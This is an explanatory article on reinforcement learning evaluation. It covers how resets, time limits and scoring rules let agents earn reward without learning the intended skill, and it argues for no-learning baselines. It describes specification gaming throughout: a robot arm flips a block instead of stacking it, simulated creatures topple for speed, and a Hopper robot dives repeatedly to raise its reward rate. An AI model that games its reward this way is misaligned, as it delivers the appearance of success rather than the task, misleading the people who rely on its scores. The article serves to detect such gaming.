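# Detecting reward obtained without learning in reinforcement learning evaluation

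## What a reward total can and cannot show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and observes the new state. Sutton and Barto describe this process in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). A robot learning to walk might receive a reward proportional to its forward motion at each time step. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

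An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. Formally, a policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state, so a program that ignores the state and flips a coin has a policy, as does one that always takes the same action. Training changes the policy based on the rewards that followed earlier actions. If the experimenters then switch learning off, the policy is frozen, and they can test it like any other fixed program.

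To compare policies, experimenters have to reduce a stream of rewards to one number. The simplest choice is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode or another stated period:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

Here $T$ is the final time step. The formula suits episodic tasks, which are divided into separate attempts (episodes), such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode ends in a reset, which returns the agent, the world or both to a starting state. Nothing after a reset counts towards the episode before it.

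Other tasks, called continuing tasks, have no natural end and no separate attempts. A plain sum of rewards is useless for these tasks because it can grow without limit. One remedy is to discount later rewards so that they count less. Another is to use the reward rate, the average reward per time step.

Continuing tasks can still contain resets. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, built continuing tasks from standard episodic simulations by treating each reset as an ordinary event with a penalty and averaging the rewards from before and after it together. (Respawning in many video games is a partial reset, since it resets only the agent's body while the rest of the world carries on.) Telling a continuing task from an episodic one therefore requires checking whether rewards after a reset still count, not just whether resets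 occur.

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, note that typical episodic set-ups reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, so an agent runs unaided for a few seconds to a few minutes. They distinguish two ways of scoring an agent, which can do well on one and badly on the other. The first places a trained policy in a starting state and adds up its discounted reward from there. The second averages reward over the agent's whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning. For a cleaning robot, the first measures how well it can clean a messy home, and the second measures how clean the home stays.

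### From a high score to a learned skill

People run an evaluation to find out whether an agent can walk, balance a pole or handle a customer's request, and seldom care about the reward itself. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares this with putting rats in a maze, where the researcher wants to find out how rats learn and explore, not how well they run mazes. The intended skill is the ability that the people running the evaluation say the score measures. People usually argue from score to skill in two steps. They infer from a high score that the policy has the skill, and then, because it has the skill after training, that the agent learned it from the reward.

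The first step needs a premise: a policy without the skill could not have collected the reward. One way to see this is to ask how much more likely the score is with the skill than without it,

$$\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{skill})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{no skill})}$$

If skilled and unskilled policies are equally likely to score 95 out of 100, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score is no evidence of skill. Sutton and Barto advise designers to choose rewards that "truly indicate what we want accomplished". That is good advice about the reward function, but an evaluation also has starting states, time limits and resets, any of which can create a side channel, a route to reward that does not require the intended skill.

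Unearned reward is reward that an untrained policy would also collect, because the starting position, the reset or the scoring rule provides it regardless of training. In one task that Wan and colleagues used, a simulated humanoid that moves at random collects a reward of about 4.6 per step as long as the simulator stands it up after each fall.

Other side channels are learned exploits, which the agent finds and comes to use through training or search. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the block over, which put the bottom face on top, instead of picking it up and placing it on the blue one. It had learned a trick that it could presumably repeat, but it had not learned to stack the blocks.

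A third failure does not affect the first step. A score can rise during training even though the reward carries no information about the task, as researchers found when they trained language models on random rewards. The trained model may really be better at the test. But the reward cannot have taught it what to do, so the improvement must have some other source, such as an ability the model already had.

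Distinguishing the three matters because a check that detects one can miss another. Testing an untrained policy exposes unearned reward, but it makes a learned exploit look like skill, since the untrained policy has not found the exploit and scores badly. If the reward was uninformative, the gap between the trained and untrained policies is real, but the reward did not cause it. To detect this, experimenters need a second training run with a reward they know to be meaningless.

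### Reward hacking and specification gaming

Reward without the intended result is usually called "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Krakovna and colleagues define the second as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Read strictly, this includes unearned reward, because an agent that passes a test by doing nothing has also satisfied the specification. In practice, people use both terms more narrowly, for learned exploits. Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student copying a classmate's homework, whereas unearned reward is more like a student handing in a blank sheet to a teacher who passes everybody.

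*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the task. It also summarizes a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward function is hackable if optimizing it can decrease the true reward. A policy that acts at random optimizes nothing, so it can collect a lot of unearned reward without hacking in this sense.

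*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour across machine learning and sorts the undesirable cases partly by where the loophole lies. Some agents game the training signal, while others break constraints that the designers thought the environment imposed. These are again learned exploits, but the distinction also applies to unearned reward, which can come from either the scoring rule or the way the environment behaves.

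Whether it matters that the agent had to learn its side channel depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Krakovna and colleagues argue that if the aim is to test a learning algorithm, a loophole is unimportant and even a good sign, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve the objective it was given. The loophole becomes a problem when somebody wants the blocks stacked. A learned exploit therefore undermines the claim that the agent has the intended skill, but leaves the claim that the algorithm can learn largely intact. Reward obtained without learning supports neither claim, which makes it the worse problem for anyone comparing algorithms.

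### A pole that falls every twenty steps

Pole-balancing is one of the oldest test problems in reinforcement learning. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. In a standard version, Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the pole starts almost upright. The attempt ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays too far from the centre of its track, or after 500 steps.

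Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the pole stays up and 0 on the step where it falls, then resets the pole to upright. A policy that always lasts 20 steps does no better than random pushing. *Emergent Models* (2026), which tests unusual controllers on this task, reports an average of about 20 to 25 steps for uniformly random pushes.

In an episodic test with a limit of 500 steps, the policy's return is 20 out of a possible 500, or 4%. If we treat the same task as continuing, the policy repeats a 21-step cycle in which 20 steps give a reward of 1 and one gives 0, so its reward rate is 20/21, or about 0.952 out of a possible 1. The policy, the pole and the reward for each step are the same in both cases. The scores differ only because the episodic return stops at the first fall, while the reward rate also includes the upright steps that each reset makes possible.

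Over 500 steps, the policy completes 23 full cycles, which take 483 steps and yield 460 points, then keeps the pole upright for 17 more steps, for a total of 477. It collects 20 of those points before its first fall and the other 457 after resets. Gymnasium's reward threshold of 475 for this task applies to a single episode, so an experimenter who added up reward across resets would wrongly pass a policy that had dropped the pole 23 times.

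More generally, a policy that lasts $K$ steps between falls has a reward rate of $K/(K+1)$ and an episodic return of $K$, up to the limit:

| Upright steps before each fall | Reward rate (share of maximum) | Episodic return (share of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 4% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 20% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 80% |

Both columns put the policies in the same order, and the reward rate accurately measures how often the pole falls, since its shortfall from 1 is $1/(K+1)$, the number of falls per step. But it is a mistake to read 95% as "nearly mastered", because the whole range from random pushing to perfect balance fits into the last five points.

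That percentage also depends on where the designer set zero. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a continuing version of pole-balancing that pays −1 on each failure and 0 otherwise, which is equivalent to subtracting 1 from every reward in the example above. The policy's reward rate is then about −0.048 and the maximum is 0, so the percentage of the maximum is undefined. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in a continuing task, but it changes the problem in an episodic task because longer episodes collect the constant more often.

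The reward given on the last step can therefore make a score uninformative in one test format but not in the other. By default, Gymnasium gives a reward of +1 on every step, including the one where the pole falls. In an episodic test, this adds a single point to each failed attempt. If an experimenter let the task continue through resets, every policy would receive exactly 1 per step, and the reward rate could not distinguish good policies from bad ones. Gymnasium's optional 0 and −1 scheme works in a continuing test, but in an undiscounted episodic test, a policy that drops the pole after 10 steps and one that drops it after 400 both score −1.

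### The no-learning baseline

Comparing the reward total with a no-learning baseline would have warned the experimenter in the pole example. A no-learning baseline is the score of a random, constant, empty or untrained policy under the same test conditions as the trained agent. A random policy picks actions by chance, a constant one repeats a single action, an empty one does nothing, and an untrained one is the learning program before any training. Their scores can differ a good deal. For example, in a task that penalizes wasted movement, a random policy loses points that an empty one keeps, so a low score for the random policy does not rule out unearned reward.

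Patterson and colleagues include "Not comparing against stupid methods" in their list of common errors. They ask whether a much simpler method, or even a random policy, could solve the problem, and say researchers should run the comparison even if earlier work did not.

In pole-balancing, random pushes keep the pole up for 20 to 25 steps on average, which is 4–5% of the episodic maximum but 95–96% of the maximum reward rate. A reward rate of 95% is therefore no evidence that a trained agent has learned anything. The random baseline also helps in recognizing progress. *Emergent Models* reports that the best controller in the main run for one of its designs averaged about 317 steps over 20 fresh episodes, compared with about 20 for random pushes. Its reward rate would be roughly 99.7%, which looks like a slight improvement on 95% without the baseline but means that the pole falls about fifteen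 times less often.

The baseline has to run under the same resets, time limits and scoring as the trained agent, because all of these affect its score. The pole example shows the effect of resets and scoring. Mountain Car, another old test problem, shows the effect of time limits. A car in a valley must reach the top of a hill, and it loses a point on every step until it does. Patterson and colleagues call a cutoff of 200 steps aggressive and recommend at least 10,000. A policy that never gets the car to the top scores −200 with a 200-step cutoff and −10,000 with a 10,000-step cutoff. An experimenter who ran the baseline with the longer cutoff and the trained agent with the shorter one could report a 9,800-point improvement from an agent that had learned nothing.

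Wan and colleagues subtract the reward rate of a uniformly random policy before they calculate percentage improvements. On a task where a robot arm reaches for targets, this showed that one algorithm did worse than the random policy, and they marked the percentage as meaningless. But when they compared training with and without occasional random resets, they used the random policy's score from the version without resets. If resets alone raise a random policy's reward, some of the reported benefit did not come from learning. The effect is probably small, because resets happened at most once per hundred steps on average, but only running the random policy with resets would settle it.

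## Simulated robots that are stood up again after a fall

In 1994 Karl Sims bred creatures in a physics simulation. Each creature consisted of connected blocks and a small neural network that drove its joints. A program scored the creatures, kept the best and made altered copies of them for the next generation. For walking, the score was average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, reports that the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault, which kept them moving for longer.

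Falling worked because the simulator started each creature upright, which gave tall bodies potential energy they had done nothing to gain. If a rigid pole topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves horizontally by half the pole's height, so a taller pole travels farther in the same ten seconds. Selecting for speed therefore favoured taller creatures.

To prevent this, Sims first ran each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum, and only then measured its speed. The exploit was learned, since evolution had to find the tall bodies, but a tall creature needed little or no control to gain speed by falling. A useful no-learning baseline would keep the evolved body and switch off its muscles.

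Another researcher, Krcah, later bred creatures to jump and had a similar problem twice. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures scored almost ten times better by kicking their foot away and toppling head first, which swung the foot into the air. Krcah discovered the trick only by watching the creatures, because the scores alone looked like superb jumping.

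### A new start after every fall

A simulated robot in a continuing task regains its starting height after every fall, whereas Sims's creatures received theirs only once per test. Hopper, for example, is a one-legged robot in a standard set of tasks built on the physics simulator MuJoCo. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) describes its reward as 1 point for each step on which it does not fall, plus its forward speed, minus a penalty for forceful movements. After a fall, the simulator instantly puts Hopper back on its foot at the starting point.

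A fallen Hopper cannot stand up by itself, so without the reset it could never hop again. The reset restores its height and balance. It also returns the robot to its starting position. Because the reward is for speed, the robot can then earn points again for ground it has already covered.

Suppose policy A earns 3 points per step and never falls. Policy B throws itself forward and earns 5 points per step for 40 steps, then falls, and the simulator stands it up again at a cost of $c$ points. B's reward rate is

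$$\frac{5 \times 40 - c}{40} = \frac{200 - c}{40}$$

B does better than A when this is more than 3, that is, when $c$ is below 80. More generally, a risky policy that earns $b$ per step for $k$ steps between falls does better than a safe one that earns $a$ per step when $c < k(b-a)$.

| Cost of a fall | A's reward rate | B's reward rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 80 | 3 | 3 |
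| 100 | 3 | 2.5 |

An episodic test of 1,000 steps stops B at its first fall. A scores 3,000 and B scores 200, before any penalty for the fall. The reward rate and the episodic return therefore rank these two policies in opposite orders, whereas they rank the policies in the pole-balancing example in the same order.

### Policies that earn more by falling more

Wan and colleagues tested this on 21 continuing tasks, 15 built from MuJoCo robots and six from Atari video games. The MuJoCo tasks came in three versions: one without resets, one in which the simulator reset the robot when it fell or flipped over, and one in which the agent decided when to reset. They trained four standard algorithms on the MuJoCo tasks (DDPG, TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and PPO), with ten runs of 3 million steps for each combination of task and algorithm. On the Atari tasks they used DQN, SAC and PPO, with 5 million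 steps per run. The agent lost 10 points each time the simulator reset a robot and 1 point for each life lost in an Atari game.

For the tasks with automatic resets, they also trained the same algorithms on episodic versions. They then ran both sets of policies in the continuing task for 10,000 steps. The policies from continuing training had the higher reward rate in 16 of 20 comparisons on MuJoCo and 17 of 18 on Atari, although some of the differences were within the noise. The effect on falls was clearest for Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forward:

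| Algorithm (Humanoid) | Reward rate, continuing training | Reward rate, episodic training | Resets, continuing training | Resets, episodic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 6.12 | 5.68 | 330.9 | 43.6 |
| TD3 | 7.92 | 5.67 | 111.6 | 0.4 |
| SAC | 8.01 | 6.16 | 163.5 | 1.4 |
| PPO | 7.65 | 5.30 | 171.5 | 66.0 |

With SAC, the policy from continuing training needed a reset about every 61 steps, and the one from episodic training about every 7,000. Choosing between them is the same as choosing between B and A. If the reward rates already include the penalty of 10 per reset, as the training reward did, the policy from continuing training earns about 2 points more per step before penalties, or 20,000 more over the test, but needs 162 more resets. It would stay ahead until the penalty reached about 124 points per reset.

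Random movement earns 4.6 per step on Humanoid, more than half of SAC's 8.01. PPO's episodically trained policy earns only 0.7 per step more than random movement.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the continuing policies earned more because aggressive movement gained more reward than the resets lost. This fits Humanoid well but cannot explain every case, because the continuing policy both earned more and needed more resets in only 10 of the 20 MuJoCo comparisons. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SAC's continuing policy simply ran better, earning 13.07 per step against 8.57 with fewer resets (0.3 against 6.7 per 10,000 steps).

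The Atari results mostly follow the Humanoid pattern. In the submarine game Seaquest, DQN earned a reward of about 0.085 per step with 24.8 resets per 10,000 steps after continuing training, and 0.046 per step with 10.6 resets per 10,000 steps after episodic training.

### What a fall should cost

One could object that if resets do little harm, falling often may be the best way to do the task, and an episodic test is wrong to penalize it. Wan and colleagues recommend continuing tasks partly because a walking robot that learns when to fall might do better overall than one that avoids falling above all else. The worked example partly supports this view. If 10 is the right penalty for a fall, B is the better policy by the stated measure and isn't cheating.

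But frequent falls did not always increase a policy's reward rate. In a follow-up experiment, Wan and colleagues trained the algorithms with a penalty of either 1 or 100 per reset, then compared reward rates without the penalty. On Humanoid, SAC earned almost the same reward per step with the low penalty (7.64) as with the high one (7.61), although its resets after falls dropped from 215.3 to 2.2 per 10,000 steps. TD3 earned more with the high penalty (7.78 against 6.21), and its resets dropped from 274.6 to 5.5.

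Policies that fall more often can still earn more reward. Before penalties were subtracted, the SAC policies trained with a reset penalty of 10 earned about 8.17 per step, more than either group in the follow-up. They would stay ahead of the careful policies trained at 100 until the penalty reached about 35 points per reset. The results also varied a lot between tasks. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced resets in 15 of 20 cases and raised the reward rate in 9. On the four-legged Ant, it raised PPO's reward rate from 2.34 to 4.08 but lowered DDPG's from 7.13 to 4.60. Wan and colleagues conclude that the penalty is partly a tuning parameter, because it affects whether an algorithm can find the best behaviour as well as which behaviour is best.

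The objection also depends on what "cheap" leaves out. A simulator stands a robot up in no time at all, whereas a real robot needs time to get up or be lifted. Suppose that this takes $d$ steps, during which the robot earns nothing. B's reward rate becomes $(200-c)/(40+d)$, and it beats A only while

$$c + 3d < 80$$

Even if falls deduct no points, B loses if getting up takes 27 steps or more. If each reset also returns the robot to the start, and resets take no steps and deduct no points, B can collect 5,000 points in 1,000 steps without ever getting further than it can travel in 40 steps. That might be fine for a robot that only has to move fast, but it would be useless for one that has to deliver something.

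Training that continues after a fall can also produce very careful policies when falls are heavily penalized. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, subtracted 100 points for each fall during training but not during testing. They compared ATRPO, an algorithm that maximizes the reward rate, with TRPO, an older one that discounts later rewards. After 10 million steps of training on Humanoid, they ran each policy until the robot fell or reached 10,000 steps. ATRPO's policies reached the end in all ten runs. TRPO's lasted a median of 452.5 steps, and none got past 4,806. In the best TRPO run, the robot was faster at first but moved more erratically and eventually fell, while the ATRPO robot was slightly slower and kept going.

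Those tests stopped at the first fall, so resets could not add to the score. ATRPO scored 50.1% more than TRPO in tests of up to 1,000 steps and 913% more in tests of up to 10,000. The gap was much larger in the longer tests because the robots had more time to fall. Both algorithms had trained with the same penalty for falling, so the penalty alone did not make the ATRPO policies stable.

Researchers disagree about how much the exact size of the reset penalty matters. Zhang and Ross found their results "largely insensitive" to it. Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, warn that the best value is hard to find and that a bad choice can hurt performance. Their algorithm instead limits how often resets may happen and adjusts the penalty automatically to stay within the limit. A designer can then decide how many falls are acceptable without knowing how many points to deduct for each one. The opposite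 effects on PPO and DDPG in the Ant task suggest that Hisaki and Ono's concern is justified, at least for some algorithms.

### A robot that dives

Farrahi and Mahmood found a clear case of unwanted diving when they adapted SAC to continuing tasks. They removed the episode boundaries, so that the algorithm treated being stood up after a fall as an ordinary event, and trained it on Hopper for a million steps. In most runs, the adapted version earned a higher average reward than ordinary episodic SAC. But its total reward between resets was less than 1,000, which is about what a Hopper scores by standing still.

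The robot could maximize its average reward by repeatedly diving forward, falling and being stood up again by the simulator. For example, a hypothetical robot that earns 4 points per step and falls after 200 steps has a return of 800 and a reward rate of about 4. A robot that stands still for 1,000 steps at 1 point each has a higher return, 1,000, but only a quarter of the reward rate.

Farrahi and Mahmood blamed the reward function. The constant point per step encourages the robot to stay up in the episodic task, but hardly affects the choice between hopping and diving in the continuing one. They removed this constant reward and subtracted 500 points for each fall. Continuing SAC then did as well as the episodic version when scored with the original reward between resets. Similar changes worked for three other robots, with penalties of 100 points for Walker2d and 50 each for Ant and Humanoid.

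They detected the problem by computing two scores for the same training run. Continuing SAC would have looked like the better hopper on average reward alone. Counting falls would also have raised suspicion, but would not have shown that the robot did worse than one standing still.

### When the agent decides when to reset

In the third version of the MuJoCo tasks, Wan and colleagues removed the automatic resets and gave the agent an extra action, a number between 0 and 1 that set the probability of a reset at that step. In principle this should help, because the agent can avoid unnecessary resets. But it also has to recognize when it is stuck, and it can now spend long periods in positions it cannot recover from.

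Many policies did about as well as with automatic resets, and PPO did better on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Humanoid, all four algorithms did considerably worse. DDPG averaged 4.10 per step, below the random policy's 4.6, and reset the robot 3,120 times in 10,000 steps, or about once every three steps. If each reset carried the usual 10-point penalty, the penalties alone lowered DDPG's average by 3.1 points per step.

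DDPG scored 0.5 below the random policy, but this is weak evidence that training made it worse. The standard error of DDPG's score was 1.30, much larger than the gap. The random policy was also tested on a different task, in which resets were automatic. A random policy that controlled its own resets would choose a reset probability of 0.5 on average, and might score much lower than 4.6. DDPG's result does show that a trained agent can fail to beat the reward an untrained one gets with automatic resets.

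### Resets that help an agent learn

In the examples so far, resets have added reward directly. They can also help an agent learn the task better, and the two effects are easy to confuse when resets continue during the test.

The first version of the tasks had no resets. Wan and colleagues chose robots that could in principle get out of any position, and created SpecialAnt, a version of Ant with more flexible legs, so that it could right itself. But none of the four algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs on Swimmer, SpecialAnt or HumanoidStandup, in which a robot lying on the ground has to stand up.

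They then added random resets with a probability of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 per step, leaving the rewards unchanged. The table gives the improvement in the final reward rate, measured from the score of a random policy:

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| HumanoidStandup | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| SpecialAnt | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |
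| Reacher | – | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Pusher | 2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |

The largest percentages can be misleading. SAC's margin over random on Swimmer grew almost fifteenfold, partly because it was so small without resets. The comparison also used the best of the three reset probabilities, which slightly favours resets.

In HumanoidStandup, the resets themselves are unlikely to have supplied the extra reward, because a reset puts the robot back on the ground and most of the reward comes from height. Wan and colleagues looked at which positions the agents visited and found two ways in which resets helped them learn. In HumanoidStandup, DDPG's robot stayed in nearly the same poor position for long periods. It could have left that position but did not explore enough to find out how, and a reset moved it out.

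Swimmer had a different problem. The angle of its front segment can grow without limit, and over the first million steps it drifted from 0 to about −50 radians, almost eight full turns. Eight full turns leave the swimmer in the same physical position, but the agent kept receiving angles it had never seen before. Resets kept the angle close to zero. To test this explanation, Wan and colleagues left out resets and converted every angle to its equivalent between −π and π. The reward rate improved by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC. Because the agents improved without resets, this is strong evidence that much of the benefit of resets on Swimmer came from easier learning.

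Resetting the agent during training and switching resets off for the test separates the two effects more cleanly. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) did this in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, with an agent that had to find a goal on a grid. At each training step, the agent had a fixed probability of returning to the start, but it kept everything it had learned. Moderate reset rates sped up learning more than they sped up the search of a random walker that learned nothing. Resets cut off roundabout journeys, so the agent more often reached the goal by a short route, and information about the reward needed fewer successful attempts to spread back to the start.

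Zhou and colleagues found that moderate reset rates helped in a version of Mountain Car with a deeper valley, where the car had to build up momentum to reach the goal. High rates hurt because they interrupted the agent before it made much progress. Resets made no difference in the ordinary valley, where the car reliably found the goal without them. The benefit of resets therefore depends on how hard the reward is to find.

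Agents also got stuck without resets in other experiments. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) saw an agent in a simulated salad-making task end up in the corners and rarely collect any reward. Sharma and colleagues trained SAC on a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish, with resets between 1,000 and 200,000 steps apart, and performance dropped sharply as resets became rarer. A change to the learning rule fixed this for the cheetah, which can practise running forever on an endless plain, but not for the fish, which has to leave its goal before it can practise reaching it again.

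Farrahi and Mahmood examined the problem more closely with Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm. They gave the arm 100 points each time it reached the target, and only then moved the target. When they reset the arm every 50 steps, SAC learned the task. Without these resets, SAC failed or learned much more slowly in most of ten runs, and the arm often stayed still or got stuck at the limit of a joint.

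In one test, Farrahi and Mahmood removed the part of SAC that encourages random movement. An agent whose action-value estimates were replaced by random ones at every step still reached targets, while one that learned its estimates normally earned no reward for most of the run. The first agent could not learn, but its constantly changing estimates kept the arm moving. In the published version of their paper (2026), they attribute the poor exploration to estimates that change too slowly. Making SAC act more randomly whenever its reward stopped improving restored the lost performance in simulation and also worked in a single run on a real robot arm.

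These experiments removed only the resets that happen after a fixed time. When Hopper or another robot fell, the simulator still stood it up, and Farrahi and Mahmood did not study learning to get up after a fall. Their results therefore show that SAC does not need timed resets, but they don't show that a robot can manage without help after falling.

### Testing a deployed policy and scoring a lifetime

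Whether reward after a reset should count depends on what the score is for. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evaluation, which rank A and B differently in the worked example. A scores higher when the deployed policy is tested until its first fall. B scores higher on lifetime reward if it behaves the same way throughout its life and falls reduce its reward only slightly.

Sharma and colleagues compared several algorithms on both measures, with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps during training. One was ordinary reinforcement learning with almost no adaptation to rare resets. The others were designed to practise the task, for example by learning to undo it so that they could try it again. On a task where a gripper moves a mug to a target, the ordinary algorithm had the highest lifetime reward, 0.012 per step, but the lowest deployed score, 0.32 out of 1. VaPRL, one of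 the algorithms designed to practise, had a lifetime reward of 0.009 per step and a deployed score of 0.98. The difference in deployed scores is large, but the difference in lifetime reward is smaller than its standard error and may be due to chance.

In a task where a robot arm has to close a door, the ordinary algorithm earned an average reward of 0.373 per step over its lifetime, out of a maximum of 1, but its final policy scored 0.00 when tested from the starting states. FBRL, which also learns to open the door so that it can practise closing it again, earned less over its lifetime (0.329) but scored a perfect 1.00 in the same test.

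Sharma and colleagues explain that the ordinary algorithm has an incentive to stay at the goal and keep collecting reward. The robot receives reward on every step that the door is closed, whether or not it could close the door again. Here the reward comes from the *lack* of a reset, because nothing reopens the door. A high lifetime score can still be what the owner wants if the aim is a closed door, but it isn't evidence that the robot can close one.

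A deployed test also has a weakness, because it usually starts from the same states that the agent saw after every reset in training. Sharma and colleagues started policies for the mug task from positions spread evenly over the whole space. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while FBRL's lost 14.3% and VaPRL's lost 2%. The last two lost less because they had spent their training getting into unfamiliar positions and out again.

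## Video-game agents that die and respawn

A video-game character that respawns after dying starts again, much like a simulated robot that is stood up after a fall. The designer has to decide how much to penalize a death and whether points from earlier lives still count.

AgarCL is a research platform based on Agar.io, an online game in which each player steers a circular cell around a flat arena. Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Cell Must Go On* to study agents that must keep learning for as long as they run. A cell gains one unit of mass from each food pellet it eats and all the mass of any smaller cell it swallows. It loses 0.2% of its mass every second and moves more slowly as it grows. It can also split in two or eject some of its mass. In the full game, the agent shares the arena with 500 pellets, ten viruses that can break up large cells, and eight bots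 that follow fixed rules.

Every cell starts with a mass of 25. If a larger cell eats the agent's cell, the agent respawns at 25 and the cell that ate it keeps the mass it gained. Nothing else resets, and the run goes on.

### Adding up changes in mass

The reward at each step is the change in the agent's mass since the step before:

$$R_t = m_t - m_{t-1}$$

In the sum of these rewards, each intermediate mass appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

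$$(m_1 - m_0) + (m_2 - m_1) + \dots + (m_T - m_{T-1}) = m_T - m_0$$

The changes in a cell's value form a telescoping sum, so a cell that starts at 25 and ends at 125 has a total change of 100, whatever happened in between.

The masses cancel across a death only if the reward includes the drop back to 25. Suppose an agent has five lives, and its cell grows from 25 to 125 in each of them. Larger cells eat it at the end of the first four lives, and it is still alive when the test stops. Its total depends on how the reward treats the four deaths:

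| Reward at each death | Growth over five lives | Four deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mass (−100) | 500 | −400 | 100 |
| Nothing | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Mass at death minus initial mass (+100) | 500 | +400 | 900 |

Only the first total equals the final mass minus the initial mass. If deaths cost nothing and $d_i$ is the mass at the $i$-th death, the total becomes

$$(m_T - m_0) + \sum_i (d_i - 25)$$

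A total of 500 could then come from this agent or from one that grew to 525 without dying. Dying would probably be the easier way to get it. By AgarCL's speed formula, a new cell moves about twice as fast as one with a mass of 125 and almost four times as fast as one with a mass of 525. The 525 cell also loses about one unit of mass per second, so it needs a pellet every second to stay the same size, while the 125 cell needs one every four seconds.

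Whether the reward subtracts mass lost at death matters even more for the reward rate. Cells lose more mass as they grow and the food supply is limited, so no cell can grow forever. If the reward subtracts this loss, total reward is therefore bounded, and every policy's reward rate approaches zero over a long enough run. If it doesn't, the reward rate approaches the average mass lost to deaths per step, so a huge cell that never dies would have a rate of zero and only agents that keep dying would have a positive one.

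Mohamed and colleagues remark that average reward is arguably a better fit for continuing tasks than discounted reward. In AgarCL, though, a long-run average could not tell the best player from a cell that never eats. They score agents by the undiscounted total, which does separate the two, and train them with algorithms that discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$. Discounting turns the infinite sum into

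$$-m_0 + (1-\gamma)\left(m_1 + \gamma m_2 + \gamma^2 m_3 + \dots\right)$$

These algorithms therefore optimize a weighted average of future mass. This goal is sensible, and the drop in mass at a death lowers that average.

### Whether dying costs mass or earns it

According to Mohamed and colleagues, a respawning agent "receives a reward equal to its death mass minus its initial mass". Read literally, this rule would give the agent in the example 100 points for each death and a total of 900. It would also contradict the purpose they state in the same sentence, to discourage agents from using death as a reset without penalty.

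The reward formula gives the opposite sign. When a cell with a mass of 125 dies and respawns at 25, the change in mass is −100. AgarCL's *Environment Details* page defines the default reward the same way, as the current mass minus the previous mass, plus an optional death penalty that is set to 0. The sentence most likely describes the size of the loss and leaves out the minus sign.

Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2026) corrected a formula that had made larger cells faster instead of slower in the version published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, but left the sentence about respawning almost unchanged. A diagram in this version gives a different reward formula, which contains a factor of 0.998, the share of its mass that a cell keeps after one second. The reward that agents received included this natural loss of mass. If the factor had cancelled out the loss, a cell that ate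 nothing would have scored about 0, but agents scored −975 in one test that started at a mass of 1,000.

The published scores also suggest that deaths are penalized. The scores appear to be running totals, since no cell could lose 975 units per step for long. The trained agents played the full game for 160 million frames, enough for about 44,000 one-minute lives. If deaths were not penalized, a random policy that was one unit above its starting mass at each death would score about 44,000 over that many lives. The random policy scored 0.06. This evidence is indirect, because the random policy may have had a shorter run. A direct check would be to let a bot eat a cell with a mass of 125 and print the reward, which should be −100.

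The optional penalty may also cause errors. *Environment Details* describes it as a number to subtract when the agent is eaten, but the example code in AgarCL's *Basic Usage* sets it to −100. If the program subtracts the number as described, anyone who copies the example will give the agent an extra 100 points for every death.

Mohamed and colleagues describe AgarCL's penalty for dying as a precaution. They do not report any agent that learned to collect points by getting eaten and respawning.

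Earlier researchers penalized death much more heavily. In *Sampled Policy Gradient for Learning to Play the Game Agar.io*, Wiehe, Drugan and colleagues (2018) also used the change in mass as the reward, but a dying agent lost 1.4 times its mass plus a fixed 40 points. A death at a mass of 125 would subtract 215 points, lowering the total in the five-life example to −360. They reasoned that dying is worse than otherwise losing the same mass because the agent has to start again from nothing, but they noted that agents could learn the game without these extra penalties.

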